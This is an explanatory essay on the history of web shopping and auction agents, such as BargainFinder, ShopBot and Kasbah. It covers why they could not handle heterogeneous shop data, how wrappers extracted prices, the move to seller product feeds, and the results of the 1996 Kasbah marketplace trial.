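# Shopping and auction agents: why they could not work across different data, and what acting for an owner requires

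## What shopbots and auction bots were, and what heterogeneous data means

Shopping and auction agents are programs that search the web for goods, compare offers, and bid or bargain on behalf of a person or firm. The first appeared in the mid-1990s, when online shops were also new. Fasli recounts in *Shopbots* that technology analysts of the time expected them to have a huge effect on sellers. Ten years later, the bots had fallen well short of that. In 2006 three computer scientists, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, wrote that the existing bots were handcrafted for particular tasks and could do little with heterogeneous data, meaning data on the same kind of thing that differ from source to source. Apart from the data problem they described, some shops refused to deal with the bots and some people did not want to entrust purchases to them, but it is harder to determine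 how much this mattered.

In this field, an *agent* is a program that carries out a task for someone and has some freedom to choose its own steps. Its *owner* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *shopbot* is an agent that queries several sellers and compares their offers for a buyer. An *auction bot* is a program that bids for its owner in an online auction.

Guttman, Moukas and Maes surveyed the early systems in *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (1998). Andersen Consulting's BargainFinder looked up the price of a given music CD at several online stores. Jango, a more advanced shopbot, grew out of ShopBot, a research program that learned to read the sites of unfamiliar online shops. Jango could also initiate an order, according to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on line shopping* (1997). PersonaLogic narrowed a range of products to those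 with the features a shopper demanded. Firefly recommended music and books that people with similar taste had rated highly.

For auctions, eBay offered proxy bidding, in which the buyer sets a maximum and a simple program raises the bid up to that amount. A separate service, eSnipe, placed its customers' bids late in the auction. The Michigan AuctionBot, despite its name, was a server that ran auctions, and the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's described it in 1998 as open to both people and software agents. Fishmarket hosted tournaments between bidding programs. In Kasbah, built at the MIT Media Lab, buyers' and sellers' agents bargained over price in a marketplace of classified advertisements. Agents in Tete-a-Tete, from the same laboratory, also bargained over delivery times, warranties and return policies.

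Guttman and colleagues split a purchase into six stages, from noticing a need to judging the product afterwards. The agents mostly handled the middle stages, where a buyer chooses a product, chooses a merchant and negotiates terms. The survey's table lists no system at the purchase and delivery stage, although Jango had an ordering function. Connecting systems from different stages would have taken a lot of work because nobody had designed them to work together.

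### What acting for an owner adds

A search engine returns pages, and the person who typed the query reads them, discards most and decides. Guttman and colleagues define software agents as programs "to which one can delegate (aspects of) a task", and emphasise that they are personalised, run continuously and are semi-autonomous. So an agent needs its owner's criteria as well as the query, and has to apply them while the owner is doing something else.

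Kasbah's agents could also commit their owners to a deal. Once one agent had made an offer and the other had accepted, both were bound, as Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues explain in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. A bad bid costs the owner money, while a bad search result only wastes time, and the seller wants to know whether anyone will honor the bid. Two of the requirements that Kirrane (2021) collects from the agent literature in *Intelligent Software Web Agents* address these concerns, though a program that only fetches pages can mostly do without them. Responsibility means acting within the authority that the owner has given the agent, and identification means that others can verify both the agent and whoever it represents.

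Guttman and colleagues thought delegating a task to an agent was more appropriate when automation saves more time or money, the owner's preferences are easier to express, a poor decision carries less risk, and a missed opportunity means a greater loss. Looking up a known CD at several shops fits these criteria well, but a gift is hard to specify and a car is expensive to get wrong. Fasli adds that buyers may also use a shopbot so they can blame it if the purchase turns out badly.

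### The vision of 2001

The best-known picture of what agents might do on the Web comes from *The Semantic Web*, a *Scientific American* article by Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001). The article opens with a family errand and proposes extending the existing Web so that pages carry statements with defined meanings for programs alongside the text for people.

Pete and Lucy agree to share the driving for their mother, who has to see a specialist and then attend a series of physiotherapy sessions. At the doctor's office, Lucy instructs her agent through a handheld browser. The agent gets the details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks up several lists of providers. It keeps the providers that the mother's insurance covers, that are within 20 miles of her home, and that trusted services rate as excellent or very good. It then tries to fit their open appointments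 around Pete's and Lucy's schedules, and produces a plan a few minutes later.

Pete doesn't like the plan. The hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour, so he has his own agent repeat the search with stricter preferences about place and time. Lucy's agent supplies access certificates and shortcuts to the data it has already sorted. The new plan has a much closer clinic and earlier times, but it comes with two warnings. Pete would have to move a few minor appointments, and the insurer's list does not show this clinic under physiotherapists, although the agent has verified its status by other means. Brother and sister both accept the new plan.

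None of this requires a very clever program, according to Berners-Lee and colleagues, because most of the work has gone into the clinic's web page. The page states in machine-readable form that a Dr. Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and that the booking script takes a range of dates in a particular notation. The office manager, who never studied computing, added these statements with off-the-shelf software. The terms link to *ontologies*, machine-readable definitions of a domain's terms and the relations between them, so a program that has never used the clinic's data can follow the links to find out how. Agents find unfamiliar services through directories that work like the Yellow Pages. In the article's example, Lucy's agent also agrees on a fee with a service that finds providers.

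The story assumes that everyone has already cooperated. The doctor, the insurer and the clinics have all published the data the agents need, and no clinic objects to being ranked against its rivals. Lucy's agent deals with Pete's in what the article calls "complete trust", but Lucy and Pete are brother and sister, and such trust is harder to establish between a customer and a shop. Berners-Lee and colleagues did consider dealings between strangers. They wanted digital signatures to show who had made a statement and proofs that let one program check another's conclusion. In their illustration, the agent reserves appointments only tentatively until the owners approve. They said little about commerce. They wrote that online catalogues with semantic markup "will benefit both buyers and sellers", but their only argument for the benefit to sellers was a remark that small businesses would find it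 easier to set up transactions.

### The verdict of 2006

Five years later, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall conceded in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006) that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Shopbots and auction bots abounded, but they were "essentially handcrafted for particular tasks" and had little ability to interact with heterogeneous data and information types. Unlike Lucy's agent, which could deal with a clinic it had just discovered, BargainFinder could deal only with stores for which a programmer had written instructions.

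Some commentators had concluded by then that the Semantic Web had failed. Shadbolt and colleagues replied that agents "can only flourish when standards are well established". They thought that RDF, OWL and other languages for stating what a site's data mean had made steady progress since 2001. They saw an early sign of success in e-science, where researchers were already using ontologies. They argued that the Web itself had begun the same way, with particle physicists at CERN using its protocol, HTTP, before the rest of the world did. Hendler had taken a similar view in *Agents and the Semantic Web* (2001). He agreed with a sceptical speaker that the infrastructure for web agents was not in place, but thought it far too pessimistic to call the whole vision science fiction.

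The 2001 article warned that standardisation "can only go so far" because nobody can anticipate every future need. That warning was about a fixed list of functions for devices and services to advertise. It does not contradict Shadbolt and colleagues, who had in mind standard languages in which anyone could define new terms.

Their thesis gives a necessary condition and leaves open whether it is sufficient. The comparison with CERN is also weaker than it looks, since physicists on a joint experiment want to share their data and rival shops may not. Later assessments do not settle the matter. Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, found much research and talk but few real-world implementations. Verborgh (2015), in *Fostering intelligence by enabling it*, saw no agents and no sign that any would appear soon. In 2021, Kirrane still considered the vision unrealised, but acknowledged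 that semantic technologies had proved effective for representing knowledge, reasoning and integrating data. This complicates the thesis. If the technologies worked and the agents still did not appear, then either the parties that agents have to deal with never widely adopted the standards, or something else was also missing. The first explanation preserves the thesis but leaves open why those parties had not adopted the standards.

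### One camera, three shops

"Heterogeneous data" covers several problems that need different solutions. In *Changing Focus on Interoperability in Information Systems*, Sheth distinguishes system, syntax, structure and semantics. A tutorial slide from W3C, the Web's standards body, titled *Interoperability requires conventions about*, lists the last three. For shopping, the useful division is into format, structure, meaning and procedure.

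*Format* is the notation the data arrive in. One shop may offer only HTML, the language of web pages. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) complained in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* that HTML defines how to display information, not what it means. Another shop may supply JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled values. *Structure* is how a source divides up information and where it puts each piece, including whether it uses one price field or three. Berners-Lee and colleagues imagine a database in which field 5 holds the zip code. An outside program can't identify what that field holds unless someone supplies that information.

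*Meaning* is what a value or a word stands for. In an example from the 2001 article, a firm hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clown service copies the addresses from the firm's database without knowing that they are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. The reverse problem occurs when two databases use different names for the same thing, such as "zip code" and "postal code". In Fasli's shopping examples, some sellers' prices include tax and shipping while others' do not, and one seller's "guarantee" may be another's "warranty".

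*Procedure* is the steps needed to get the data or act on them, such as how to search, bid or pay. For example, the booking script that Lucy's agent encountered accepted dates in only one notation.

An invented example shows all four together. An owner wants a particular new camera, delivered, with two years' cover against faults, at the lowest total price. Three shops stock it, and sales tax is 20 per cent.

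| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | HTML page | JSON file | HTML page |
| Structure | One price, £480, in a line of text | Three fields: net price £395, tax £79, delivery £9 | Highest bid so far, £390; tax and delivery terms on a separate page |
| Meaning | Price includes tax and delivery; "two-year guarantee" covers faults | Net price excludes tax and delivery; "24-month warranty" covers faults | Bid excludes tax and £10 delivery; "guarantee" means a refund within 30 days |
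| Procedure | Use the search box, fill a basket, pay by card | Send a product code and an account key; order with a second message | Register, bid at least £5 more than the highest bid, wait until Sunday, pay if no one bids higher |

A crude shopbot that takes the first price it finds at each shop will read £480, £395 and £390 and recommend Shop C. But the full price of Shop A's camera is £480, and Shop B's is £395 + £79 + £9 = £483. At Shop C the next bid has to be £395, which comes to £474 with tax and £484 with delivery if nobody else bids. Ranked by full price, the shops are in the reverse of the shopbot's order, and Shop C's camera does not come with the cover the owner asked for.

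If all three shops switched to JSON and put their headline figure in a single field called "price", the figures would no longer differ in format or structure. The program would read the same £480, £395 and £390 as before, only more reliably. If the shops also agreed that "price" means the total to pay and "guarantee" means cover against faults, the program could compare A and B correctly, but not C, whose final price does not exist until the auction closes. Even a program that compares the offers perfectly cannot necessarily buy anything. At Shop B it needs an account. At Shop C a bid commits the owner until Sunday, so an agent that bids there and buys from Shop A before then may leave its owner with two cameras.

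### Rival explanations

Shadbolt and colleagues' explanation, that standards were missing, had support among people who built shopping agents. Guttman and colleagues noted in 1998 that there was no standard way to define or access merchants' offers, and thought the greatest changes might come once standards described goods and services unambiguously. But they saw it as an open question who should define the terms and maintain them as they changed. If this explanation is right, agents should do well wherever shops adopt a common vocabulary, and badly elsewhere.

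Doorenbos and colleagues, who built ShopBot, found it hard to imagine a markup language expressive enough for everything on the Web yet simple enough for everyone to adopt, so they wrote software to handle shops' existing sites. On this view, the limitation was in the software, and better software would be able to use more shops without the shops changing anything.

Neither account makes much allowance for shops that do not want shopbots to visit. Fasli points out that sellers already hold their product data in tidy databases, while shopbots have to work from pages generated from them. Some of the mess therefore comes from what sellers choose to expose. Guttman and colleagues report that a third of the CD merchants BargainFinder queried blocked it, while an equal number of little-known merchants asked to join. If sellers' refusal was the main obstacle, some shops would keep blocking agents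 no matter how good the standards and software became, and the sellers most eager to let agents in would be those with low prices or few customers.

After early tests of Kasbah, Chavez and colleagues simplified its agents because people seemed uncomfortable delegating a sale or purchase to a program whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. The researchers came to suspect that users' acceptance limited such agents more than AI technology did. This impression came from tests of one system, and early users of any technology may be wary. But it suggests that owners would let agents search and compare while doing the buying themselves, even at shops that welcomed agents.

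The four explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate because one cause can produce another. BargainFinder compared shops on price alone, and merchants who had put effort into other services objected. Fasli expected sellers to become more willing to cooperate once shopbots could compare delivery and warranties too. If that is right, weak software or a missing standard originally caused some of what looks like sellers' refusal.

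## How a shopbot read a shop's web pages

Online shops of the late 1990s typically generated their pages from a database. When a customer searched, a program at the shop looked up the matching records and inserted them into a page template. Arasu and Garcia-Molina's *Extracting Structured Data from Web Pages* gives the example of Amazon, which laid out the author, title and comments in the same way on all its book pages. The finished page usually showed the values without marking which one was the price, and a shopbot got the same page as a person. It could send a query through the search box, but only the shop's own program handled the records.

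Etzioni, who helped build ShopBot and then Jango, saw access through the search box as an advance. He told the Puget Sound Business Journal in 1997 that most of the "spiders" that index the Web couldn't get into databases, but Jango could query them. Fasli focuses more on the format of the results, which programs usually read by screen-scraping. The program submitted a query, searched the returned HTML for the item's name, and took the nearest string with a currency sign as the price.

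A *wrapper* is code that turns one website's pages into structured records. BargainFinder's store-by-store instructions were handwritten wrappers. Etzioni (1996) called hand coding convenient but thought it could not keep up with the growth of the Web. Handwritten wrappers could also go out of date. When Doorenbos and colleagues tried BargainFinder, it attempted to shop at eight stores. It worked at three, was blocked by three, and found nothing at the other two. The researchers found products at those two by hand and suspected that BargainFinder's code for them was buggy or old.

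They wanted ShopBot to need only the address of a shop's home page, and to work out the rest by itself.

### How ShopBot learned a shop

ShopBot relied on three habits of online shops, which Doorenbos and colleagues call regularities. The *navigation regularity* is that shops make it easy to get from the home page to a particular product, for example with a searchable index. The *uniformity regularity* is that each shop describes all its goods in one format, even though formats differ widely between shops. The *vertical separation regularity* is that shops separate products with white space, so each description starts on a new line. Shops did these things for human customers, with no guarantee that they would help a program. Uniformity was the safest to rely on, because a program that generates pages from a database gives them all the same layout.

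ShopBot also needed a *domain description*, which a person wrote once for each kind of product. The description for software included some popular programs to use as test queries, the attributes to look for, and rules for recognising the different labels shops used for those attributes.

ShopBot started at the shop's home page and followed links, looking for HTML forms. It stopped after a set number of pages to avoid overloading the site. Most shops had more than one form, so ShopBot discarded those that were clearly not for searching, such as forms that asked for a name, address and phone number. To fill in the others, it compared the text in front of each field with the labels in the domain description. If several rules matched, it used the first. If none matched, it left the field blank.

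It then submitted each form with a few nonsense product names, one of them beginning "qrsabcdummy", to get examples of the shop's "not found" page. It searched for the popular products and counted a search as successful if the resulting page did not resemble those examples. If most of the searches failed, ShopBot treated the form as the wrong one.

Even a successful page contained headings, advertisements and links as well as products. ShopBot compared the successful pages with one another, ignoring references to particular products, and removed whatever they shared at the top and bottom.

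Picking out the products from what remained was the hardest step. The researchers had expected to recognise a description by the product's name or price, but names also appeared elsewhere on the page, and some shops showed the price only after another click. Standard methods for learning a format needed many examples labelled by a person, and the researchers didn't want anyone to have to label them for every new shop. So ShopBot used the page's layout. It split the page wherever a tag started a new line, reduced each tag to its bare name, and replaced every stretch of ordinary writing with the word "text".

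Suppose that a search for the finance program Quicken at an invented shop leaves these five lines:

```
<p>Your search for Quicken matched 3 items
<li><a href="q1">Quicken for Windows</a> $42.95
<li><a href="q2">Quicken for Macintosh</a> $43.50
<li><a href="q3">Quicken upgrade</a> $24.95
<p>Free delivery on orders over <b>$50</b>
```

They reduce to three abstract formats. ShopBot scored a format by adding the number of its lines that contained text, the number that contained a price, and the number that contained at least one required attribute, which in this example is the product's name.

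| Abstract format | Lines with text | Lines with a price | Lines with the name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<p>text` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `<li><a>text</a>text` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| `<p>text<b>text</b>` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The shopbot chooses the second format by a wide margin. The test products had to be popular so that the lines describing products would outnumber the rest, since shops tended to stock several versions of popular products.

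ShopBot also gave the winning format's score to the search form that had produced the page. It kept the form with the highest score and stored a *vendor description*, which recorded the form's address, how to fill it in, and how to recognise products on the pages it returned. ShopBot learned each shop in advance, typically in 5 to 15 minutes. When a user asked for a product, ShopBot filled in the stored forms at all the shops in parallel, picked out the lines in the right format, and sorted them by price.

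At the invented shop, the top result would be the $24.95 upgrade, which is no use to someone who doesn't already own Quicken. The real ShopBot also could not tell an upgrade from the full product, so upgrades, which were usually cheaper, rose to the top of its list.

### Seven shoppers and ten software shops

Doorenbos and colleagues asked seven people who were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four programs. Three of them used ShopBot. Two used the Netscape browser's search tools and had the addresses of the twelve software shops that ShopBot covered. The last two had only Netscape's search tools. The table gives the average for each group, with times in minutes and seconds.

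| Group | Time | Navigator | eXceed | Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot (3 people) | 13:20 | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Netscape and shop addresses (2) | 112:30 | $38.21 | not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
| Netscape only (2) | 58:30 | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

The difference in speed is probably real. A program that queries twelve shops at once ought to be faster than a person who visits them in turn, and the gap is more than fourfold. The evidence on prices is weaker. The ShopBot group's prices for all four programs total $259 less than those of the group with only Netscape, but eXceed accounts for $237 of that. The two groups found the same price for Quicken, and one person with the list of addresses found it for less than ShopBot did, at a site that ShopBot didn't cover.

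Oddly, the people with the list took almost twice as long as those without it. The researchers suspected that checking one shop after another was tedious and led to mistakes, but with two people in each group, one unusually slow shopper could also account for the difference.

For the next test, someone unfamiliar with ShopBot looked for online shops that sold popular software and had a search index, and found ten. ShopBot could use all ten, but the researchers had to give it the address of one shop's search form, which could be reached only through a clickable image that ShopBot could not interpret.

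The researchers had already studied four of the ten shops while designing the program, so only the other six fairly tested whether it could handle an unfamiliar site. ShopBot learned all six, but six shops are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. If it could learn only seven in ten such shops, it would still have about a 12 per cent chance of learning all six. At some of the twelve shops ShopBot covered by then, it found products but could not determine their prices. Doorenbos and colleagues also knew of several other shops whose formats it could not learn, though they took the test result as a strong sign that such shops were not common.

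The last test used a different kind of product, pop and rock CDs. After a day's work on a domain description, ShopBot could use four CD stores, while BargainFinder could use three. This shows that the method worked for products other than software and that adding a product category could be quick. It is weaker evidence of how ShopBot's learned code compares with BargainFinder's handwritten code, because three of the stores that BargainFinder tried had blocked it.

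### What remained handmade

ShopBot automated adding a shop, but people still had to supply a domain description for each new kind of product. Doorenbos and colleagues wrote that this was beyond the average user, and that even an expert would struggle without first looking into how shops sold that kind of product. They had also written special code by hand to extract prices. They planned to give ShopBot rough expected prices, so that it would treat an offer of the encyclopedia Encarta for $1 as an error rather than a bargain.

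Other limits came from the regularities ShopBot relied on. It needed a search form, so it could not use shops, often small ones, where customers could only browse by category. It assumed that each product description fitted on one line. It could not read information that a shop presented only as graphics or through Java programs. If a shop changed its search form or the format of its results, ShopBot had to learn the shop again.

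Commercial shopbots also did best with standard goods. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times tested five of them for *Search Bots Can Ease Very Real Frustrations of Online Shoppers*. All five found plenty of copies of *Blade Runner* on DVD, but none found a carpet steam cleaner that the retailer Sharper Image was featuring on its home page. The newspaper thought that bots dedicated to a single category, such as books, were by far the best. That fits with ShopBot's heavy reliance on a description of each product category, but the five bots may have missed the cleaner for a simpler reason, such as not covering Sharper Image.

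Even when a shopbot read each shop correctly, it still had to decide whether two shops were selling the same thing. *A prototype agent to assist shoppers*, which describes an experimental agent from 1998, identifies this as a limiting factor. It argues that an agent can do much useful work without precisely aligning the structure of different shops' data, but needs substantial knowledge of a domain to recognise references to the same object. ShopBot's trouble with upgrades is a small example of this problem.

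According to Fasli, shopbots using this technique also generally ignored warranty and delivery terms, because these are harder to retrieve than a number beside a currency sign. They couldn't tell which prices included tax and shipping either, so the price they reported often differed from the one on the seller's site. However, Kephart and Greenwald (2001) describe DealTime, a popular comparison service that reported expected delivery times and could work out how to split an order among several sellers for the lowest total, including shipping.

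### Learning wrappers from examples

ShopBot's way of describing a page was crude, and two members of its team soon helped to develop a more flexible one. Kushmerick, Weld and Doorenbos (1997), in *Wrapper Induction for Information Extraction*, proposed that a program should learn a wrapper from sample pages on which the correct data were already marked. They call this *wrapper induction*. Their main type of wrapper finds data by the strings of characters around them. Their own illustration is a list of telephone country codes, but the method works in the same way on a price list:

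```
<B>Today's prices</B><P>
<B>Quicken</B> <I>$42.95</I><BR>
<B>Word</B> <I>$282.71</I><BR>
<HR><B>Order by phone</B>
```

Names are in bold, between `<B>` and `</B>`, and prices are in italics, between `<I>` and `</I>`. The heading and the last line are also in bold, so the wrapper needs two more strings, `<P>` to mark the end of the heading and `<HR>` to mark the start of the closing part. It skips past `<P>`, then repeatedly reads a name and a price as long as the next `<B>` comes before the next `<HR>`. A table with K columns needs 2K + 2 strings, so this one needs six. To learn the wrapper, the program looks for strings that would extract exactly the marked data from every sample page.

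Kushmerick and colleagues selected 100 Internet resources at random from an independent index and found that wrappers of this type could handle 48 of them. This is a much better sample than ShopBot's ten shops, but it included many kinds of site, and they checked only whether a suitable wrapper existed. They tested the learning on two sites. It took an average of about 5 sample pages from an email directory, and about 29 from a telephone directory, to learn a wrapper that made no mistakes on a set of test pages.

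The samples still had to be marked. A person could do this with a mouse, in a tool the researchers built. To do it automatically, the researchers combined several *recognisers*, small programs that each spot one kind of data, such as country names. This worked even if some recognisers missed items or picked up false ones, as long as at least one was perfect. The researchers considered ShopBot more ambitious in many ways, but their wrappers could describe a wider range of pages.

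Later work needed less human help. Arasu and Garcia-Molina's method needs no labeled examples to recover the database values from pages that share a template. Dalvi, Kumar and Soliman (2011), in *Automatic Wrappers for Large Scale Web Extraction*, used dictionaries and simple text patterns to label pages with little effort, and designed the learning step to tolerate the resulting errors. A person therefore no longer had to label pages from each site.

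### Keeping wrappers working

A wrapper can fail when the shop changes its pages. If the shop in the example switches its prices from italics to bold, the wrapper will no longer find them, and someone will probably notice. But if the shop starts a sale and prints the old price in italics just before the new one, the wrapper will return the old price for every product, with no sign that anything is wrong.

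Such failures are hard to test for because prices are supposed to change. An ordinary software test compares a program's output with a stored correct answer, so it would raise an alarm every time a shop updated its stock. Kushmerick (1999), in *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance*, instead measured how similar the new output was to what the wrapper should produce. This method did substantially better than ordinary testing on 27 sites.

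Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) give an idea of how often wrappers needed attention in *Wrapper Maintenance*. They monitored 27 wrappers from May 1999 to March 2000, including ones for the booksellers Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders. Their program learned how the values in each field usually began, such as a number and then a capitalised word for a street address. Every 7 to 10 days it repeated the same queries and checked whether the new values fitted these patterns.

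A manual check of the results found 37 changes. Seven were changes to the wrappers themselves, and the other 30 were changes to the sites, slightly more than one per wrapper in ten months. At that rate, a shopbot that covered fifty shops would face more than one change a week. The program caught 35 of the 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms, one of them because share prices had mostly fallen on the day it learned the pattern and mostly risen on the day of the test. The researchers also tried automatic repair on ten sources. The repaired wrappers extracted 80 per cent of the data they should have, and 90 per cent of what they extracted was correct.

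These checks test the form of the data. They would detect a missing dollar sign, but might well miss an old price given in place of a sale price, since the two look alike.

How much a site changed also depended on its traffic. In *Changes in Webpage Structure over Time*, Dontcheva, Drucker and colleagues (2007) followed some 12,000 pages from 20 websites for five months. Pages on sites with little traffic hardly changed in structure. Pages on busy sites mostly changed in minor ways, but some busy sites changed drastically every couple of months. If shops followed the same pattern, the busiest ones would have taken the most work to keep up with.

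Menczer, Street and Monge wrote in *Adaptive Assistants for Customized E-Shopping* (2002) that many sellers had no interest in competing on price and used complex, changing HTML to make extraction difficult. They chose to stay out of this "arms race" between wrappers and web pages. For their own shopping agent, IntelliShopper, they went back to writing wrappers by hand, but in a small special-purpose language that let them add a seller in minutes. The prototype covered auctions at eBay, Yahoo and Amazon.

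Handwritten code could also reconcile differences in notation that a learned page format would have left alone. One auction site showed the absence of bids as "0" and another as a dash. A single site might give an auction's end time as 6:30 p.m. and later as "in 10 minutes". IntelliShopper converted these to common values before storing them. Menczer and colleagues still thought their approach would be much more robust if sellers provided an open interface.

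### From scraping to product feeds

By the early 2000s, the main comparison services had found another way to get the data. According to Fasli, mySimon and DealTime compiled catalogues provided by sellers, who paid to be listed. A *product feed* is a structured file or interface through which a seller supplies its catalogue to others. Google's product search, Froogle, accepted information from sellers and also picked out product pages as Google crawled the Web. The travel sites Kayak and SideStep still searched sellers' sites, but with permission or under a formal partnership, and in some cases for a commission on clicks or sales.

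A feed removes most of the difficulties described so far. The seller exports the records from its database, so nobody has to guess which number is the price, and redesigning the website doesn't affect the feed. In the camera example, feeds solve the problems of format and structure. How far they solve the problem of meaning depends on which fields the comparison site asks for and how carefully it defines them. Fasli found that buyers still could not use these sites to compare warranties and delivery options, though DealTime's handling of shipping shows that some progress was possible.

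It isn't clear how far technical problems caused the shift from independent shopbots to ones that worked for sellers. Fasli blames these problems, together with blocking by sellers, for the demise of independent shopbots. Menczer and colleagues emphasise money. Shoppers were reluctant to pay for a shopbot and sellers were willing to, so the services that survived worked for sellers. Jango's history fits this account. It could get around blocking because its requests came from the user's own browser, and it was built on ShopBot's learning method. Yet Excite, the web portal that bought it, soon replaced it with a service driven by sellers. The two explanations overlap, because maintaining wrappers for hundreds of shops costs money, and a free service has to get that money from someone other than its users.

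In 1997 Kushmerick and colleagues set aside protocols for exchanging data, arguing that these required cooperation from the owners of the information, which was rare. A few years later, sellers were paying to hand over their catalogues to comparison sites that would bring them customers. They did not need a shared ontology to do this, only a file in the layout the site requested. This weakens the idea that sellers could not provide usable data until the Web had a common language for it.

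A service that relies on feeds compares only the sellers that have joined, whereas ShopBot could use a shop whose owner had never heard of it. White (2000) asked in the Wall Street Journal article *No Comparison* why shopping bots had not set off the brutal price wars that people had expected. Part of the reason may be that, as Menczer and colleagues point out, the participating sellers often did not have the best prices. A shopper who sorted the results by price would see the cheapest participating seller first, with no indication of which shops were missing.

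## How auction and bargaining agents worked inside one market

The researchers who ran Kasbah, the MIT Media Lab's marketplace, also wrote its agents, decided which messages the agents could exchange and drew up the list of goods. Unlike shopbots, these agents therefore never had to read whatever pages each shop produced. Kasbah gives some idea of what remains difficult about trading through an agent once the data are uniform.

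### How a Kasbah agent bargained

Chavez and Maes write in *Kasbah* that the system began as an attempt to reinvent classified advertisements. Its agents went looking for trading partners and haggled with them, instead of waiting for someone to notice an advertisement.

To create a selling agent, the owner described the item and set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, and a strategy for lowering the price from one to the other. A buying agent worked the same way in reverse, raising its offer up to a highest acceptable price. Owners could change these settings at any time. In the first prototype, they could also require the agent to get their approval before closing a deal.

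The version the laboratory tested in October 1996 allowed only two kinds of request. An agent could ask another for its current price, or make a binding offer and get a yes or no. Agents could not broadcast messages or listen to other agents' conversations.

The marketplace ran the agents in turn. On its turn, a selling agent found the buying agent with the highest current price and asked what that price was. It then offered to sell at that price or its own current price, whichever was higher. When another agent approached it, it accepted any offer at or above its current price.

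That current price depended only on the time and the owner's settings. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, gives an equation for a later version of the system, and it also fits the published description of the 1996 agents. With the clock starting at zero, a selling agent's price is

p(t) = p0 − (p0 − pmin)(t/T)^k

where p0 is the desired price, pmin is the lowest acceptable price and T is the time allowed. The exponent k is 1 for an "anxious" agent, 2 for a "cool-headed" one and 3 for a "greedy" one. (The greedy strategy was called "frugal" for buyers.) Suppose an owner wants 60 for a camera, will take 30, and has from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. to sell it.

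| Time | Anxious (k = 1) | Cool-headed (k = 2) | Greedy (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | 60.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| 2:00 p.m. | 45.00 | 52.50 | 56.25 |
| 3:30 p.m. | 37.50 | 43.13 | 47.34 |
| 5:00 p.m. | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

If the only buyer will pay exactly 45, the anxious agent sells at 2 p.m., the cool-headed one at about 3:15 and the greedy one at about 3:45, all for the same price. Waiting brings a higher price only if a buyer who will pay more turns up, and meanwhile the first buyer may deal with another seller. The agents did not estimate how likely either was, or consider how many rivals they had and how much interest there was in the goods.

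In the first prototype, the order of the messages could affect the price. In one logged sale, an agent was selling an ace of spades, starting at 100 and willing to go down to 50. Another was prepared to buy any spade, starting at 70 and willing to go up to 110. After about a minute and a half, the seller's agent offered 79 and the buyer's agent accepted, although its settings would have allowed it to pay about 83 by then. In that version, an agent made its offer first and asked for the other's price only if the offer failed.

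The October agents fixed this for the seller by asking first, but this worked only because the buyer's agent answered truthfully. If the buyer's agent had always replied with a very low figure, it would have received offers at the seller's own price and could have accepted any that were low enough. This did not happen in Kasbah because the same researchers had written both agents.

### The trial of 30 October 1996

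The Media Lab tested the marketplace with 171 people from industry at a one-day symposium. Many were not technically inclined, and none had heard of Kasbah. Each received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The objects were of nine kinds: cameras, watches, mugs, lunch pails, canvas bags, boxes of chocolates and three different books. At the end of the day, participants could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits, which gave them a reason to care about prices.

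Participants created agents at 20 computer kiosks, choosing from menus with a mouse. When an agent made a deal, it notified its owner by pager, and the owner went to a transaction centre to hand over the goods or the money. Halfway through the day, agents that seemed unlikely to succeed also began sending their owners tips, such as raising the maximum offer for chocolates.

Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. the marketplace had 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals. This rate was high partly because the organisers intervened. Shortly before the close, they added their own agents to distribute the remaining goods. The transaction centre also kept spare money and goods so that it could complete a deal when only one of the two parties turned up.

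Chavez and colleagues expected anxious agents to make deals more often than frugal ones, and to pay more. Both predictions were right for mugs. Ninety per cent of the anxious buying agents got a mug, at an average price of about 45, compared with 65 per cent of the frugal ones, at about 25. Anxious agents paid more than frugal ones for nearly all the goods, but for most goods other than mugs, frugal agents had the highest success rate.

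One possible explanation is that the owners kept intervening. On average, each user changed or deleted agents 6.5 times during the day, so a "frugal" agent may have succeeded because its owner had raised its price by hand. The researchers thought the time each agent took to make a deal might be a better measure, but they had not recorded it well enough to check. The comparison is also less reliable because few people chose the frugal or greedy strategies.

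People sometimes intervened because of things their agents couldn't know about. In the middle of the day, a participant spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end. People rushed to change the prices their agents would pay for watches, and the price of watches plummeted. It recovered once people learned the rumour was false. Towards the end of the day, the prices of most goods rose. Anyone with less than 70 bits could not afford the wine, and the money was about to become worthless, so they were happy to spend it on whatever they could get.

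Some people's agents also spent more than their owners had. Each agent had its own price limit but no information about what the owner's other agents were spending. If someone with 50 bits created one agent to buy a camera for up to 40 and another to buy a watch for up to 30, both agents could stay within their limits and still leave the owner unable to pay. Some owners had expected to sell things first, some had misunderstood how their agents bargained, and others assumed they could get credit or that overspending would have no consequences because the money wasn't real.

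Chavez and colleagues suggested giving all of an owner's agents a shared spending limit or direct access to the owner's account. They had also considered letting an owner link several agents so that when one made a deal, the others would stop. This would have prevented the unwanted second camera in the earlier example of three shops. They left this feature out because they thought it would take too long to teach people to use it.

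The researchers thought that users' trust limited such agents more than AI technology did. The trial did little to test this view because no group used more complex agents. In the playing-card experiment that Chavez and Maes describe, however, users were disappointed when agents did "dumb" things, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. Many would have preferred the agent to work out even the desired price from what similar goods were selling for.

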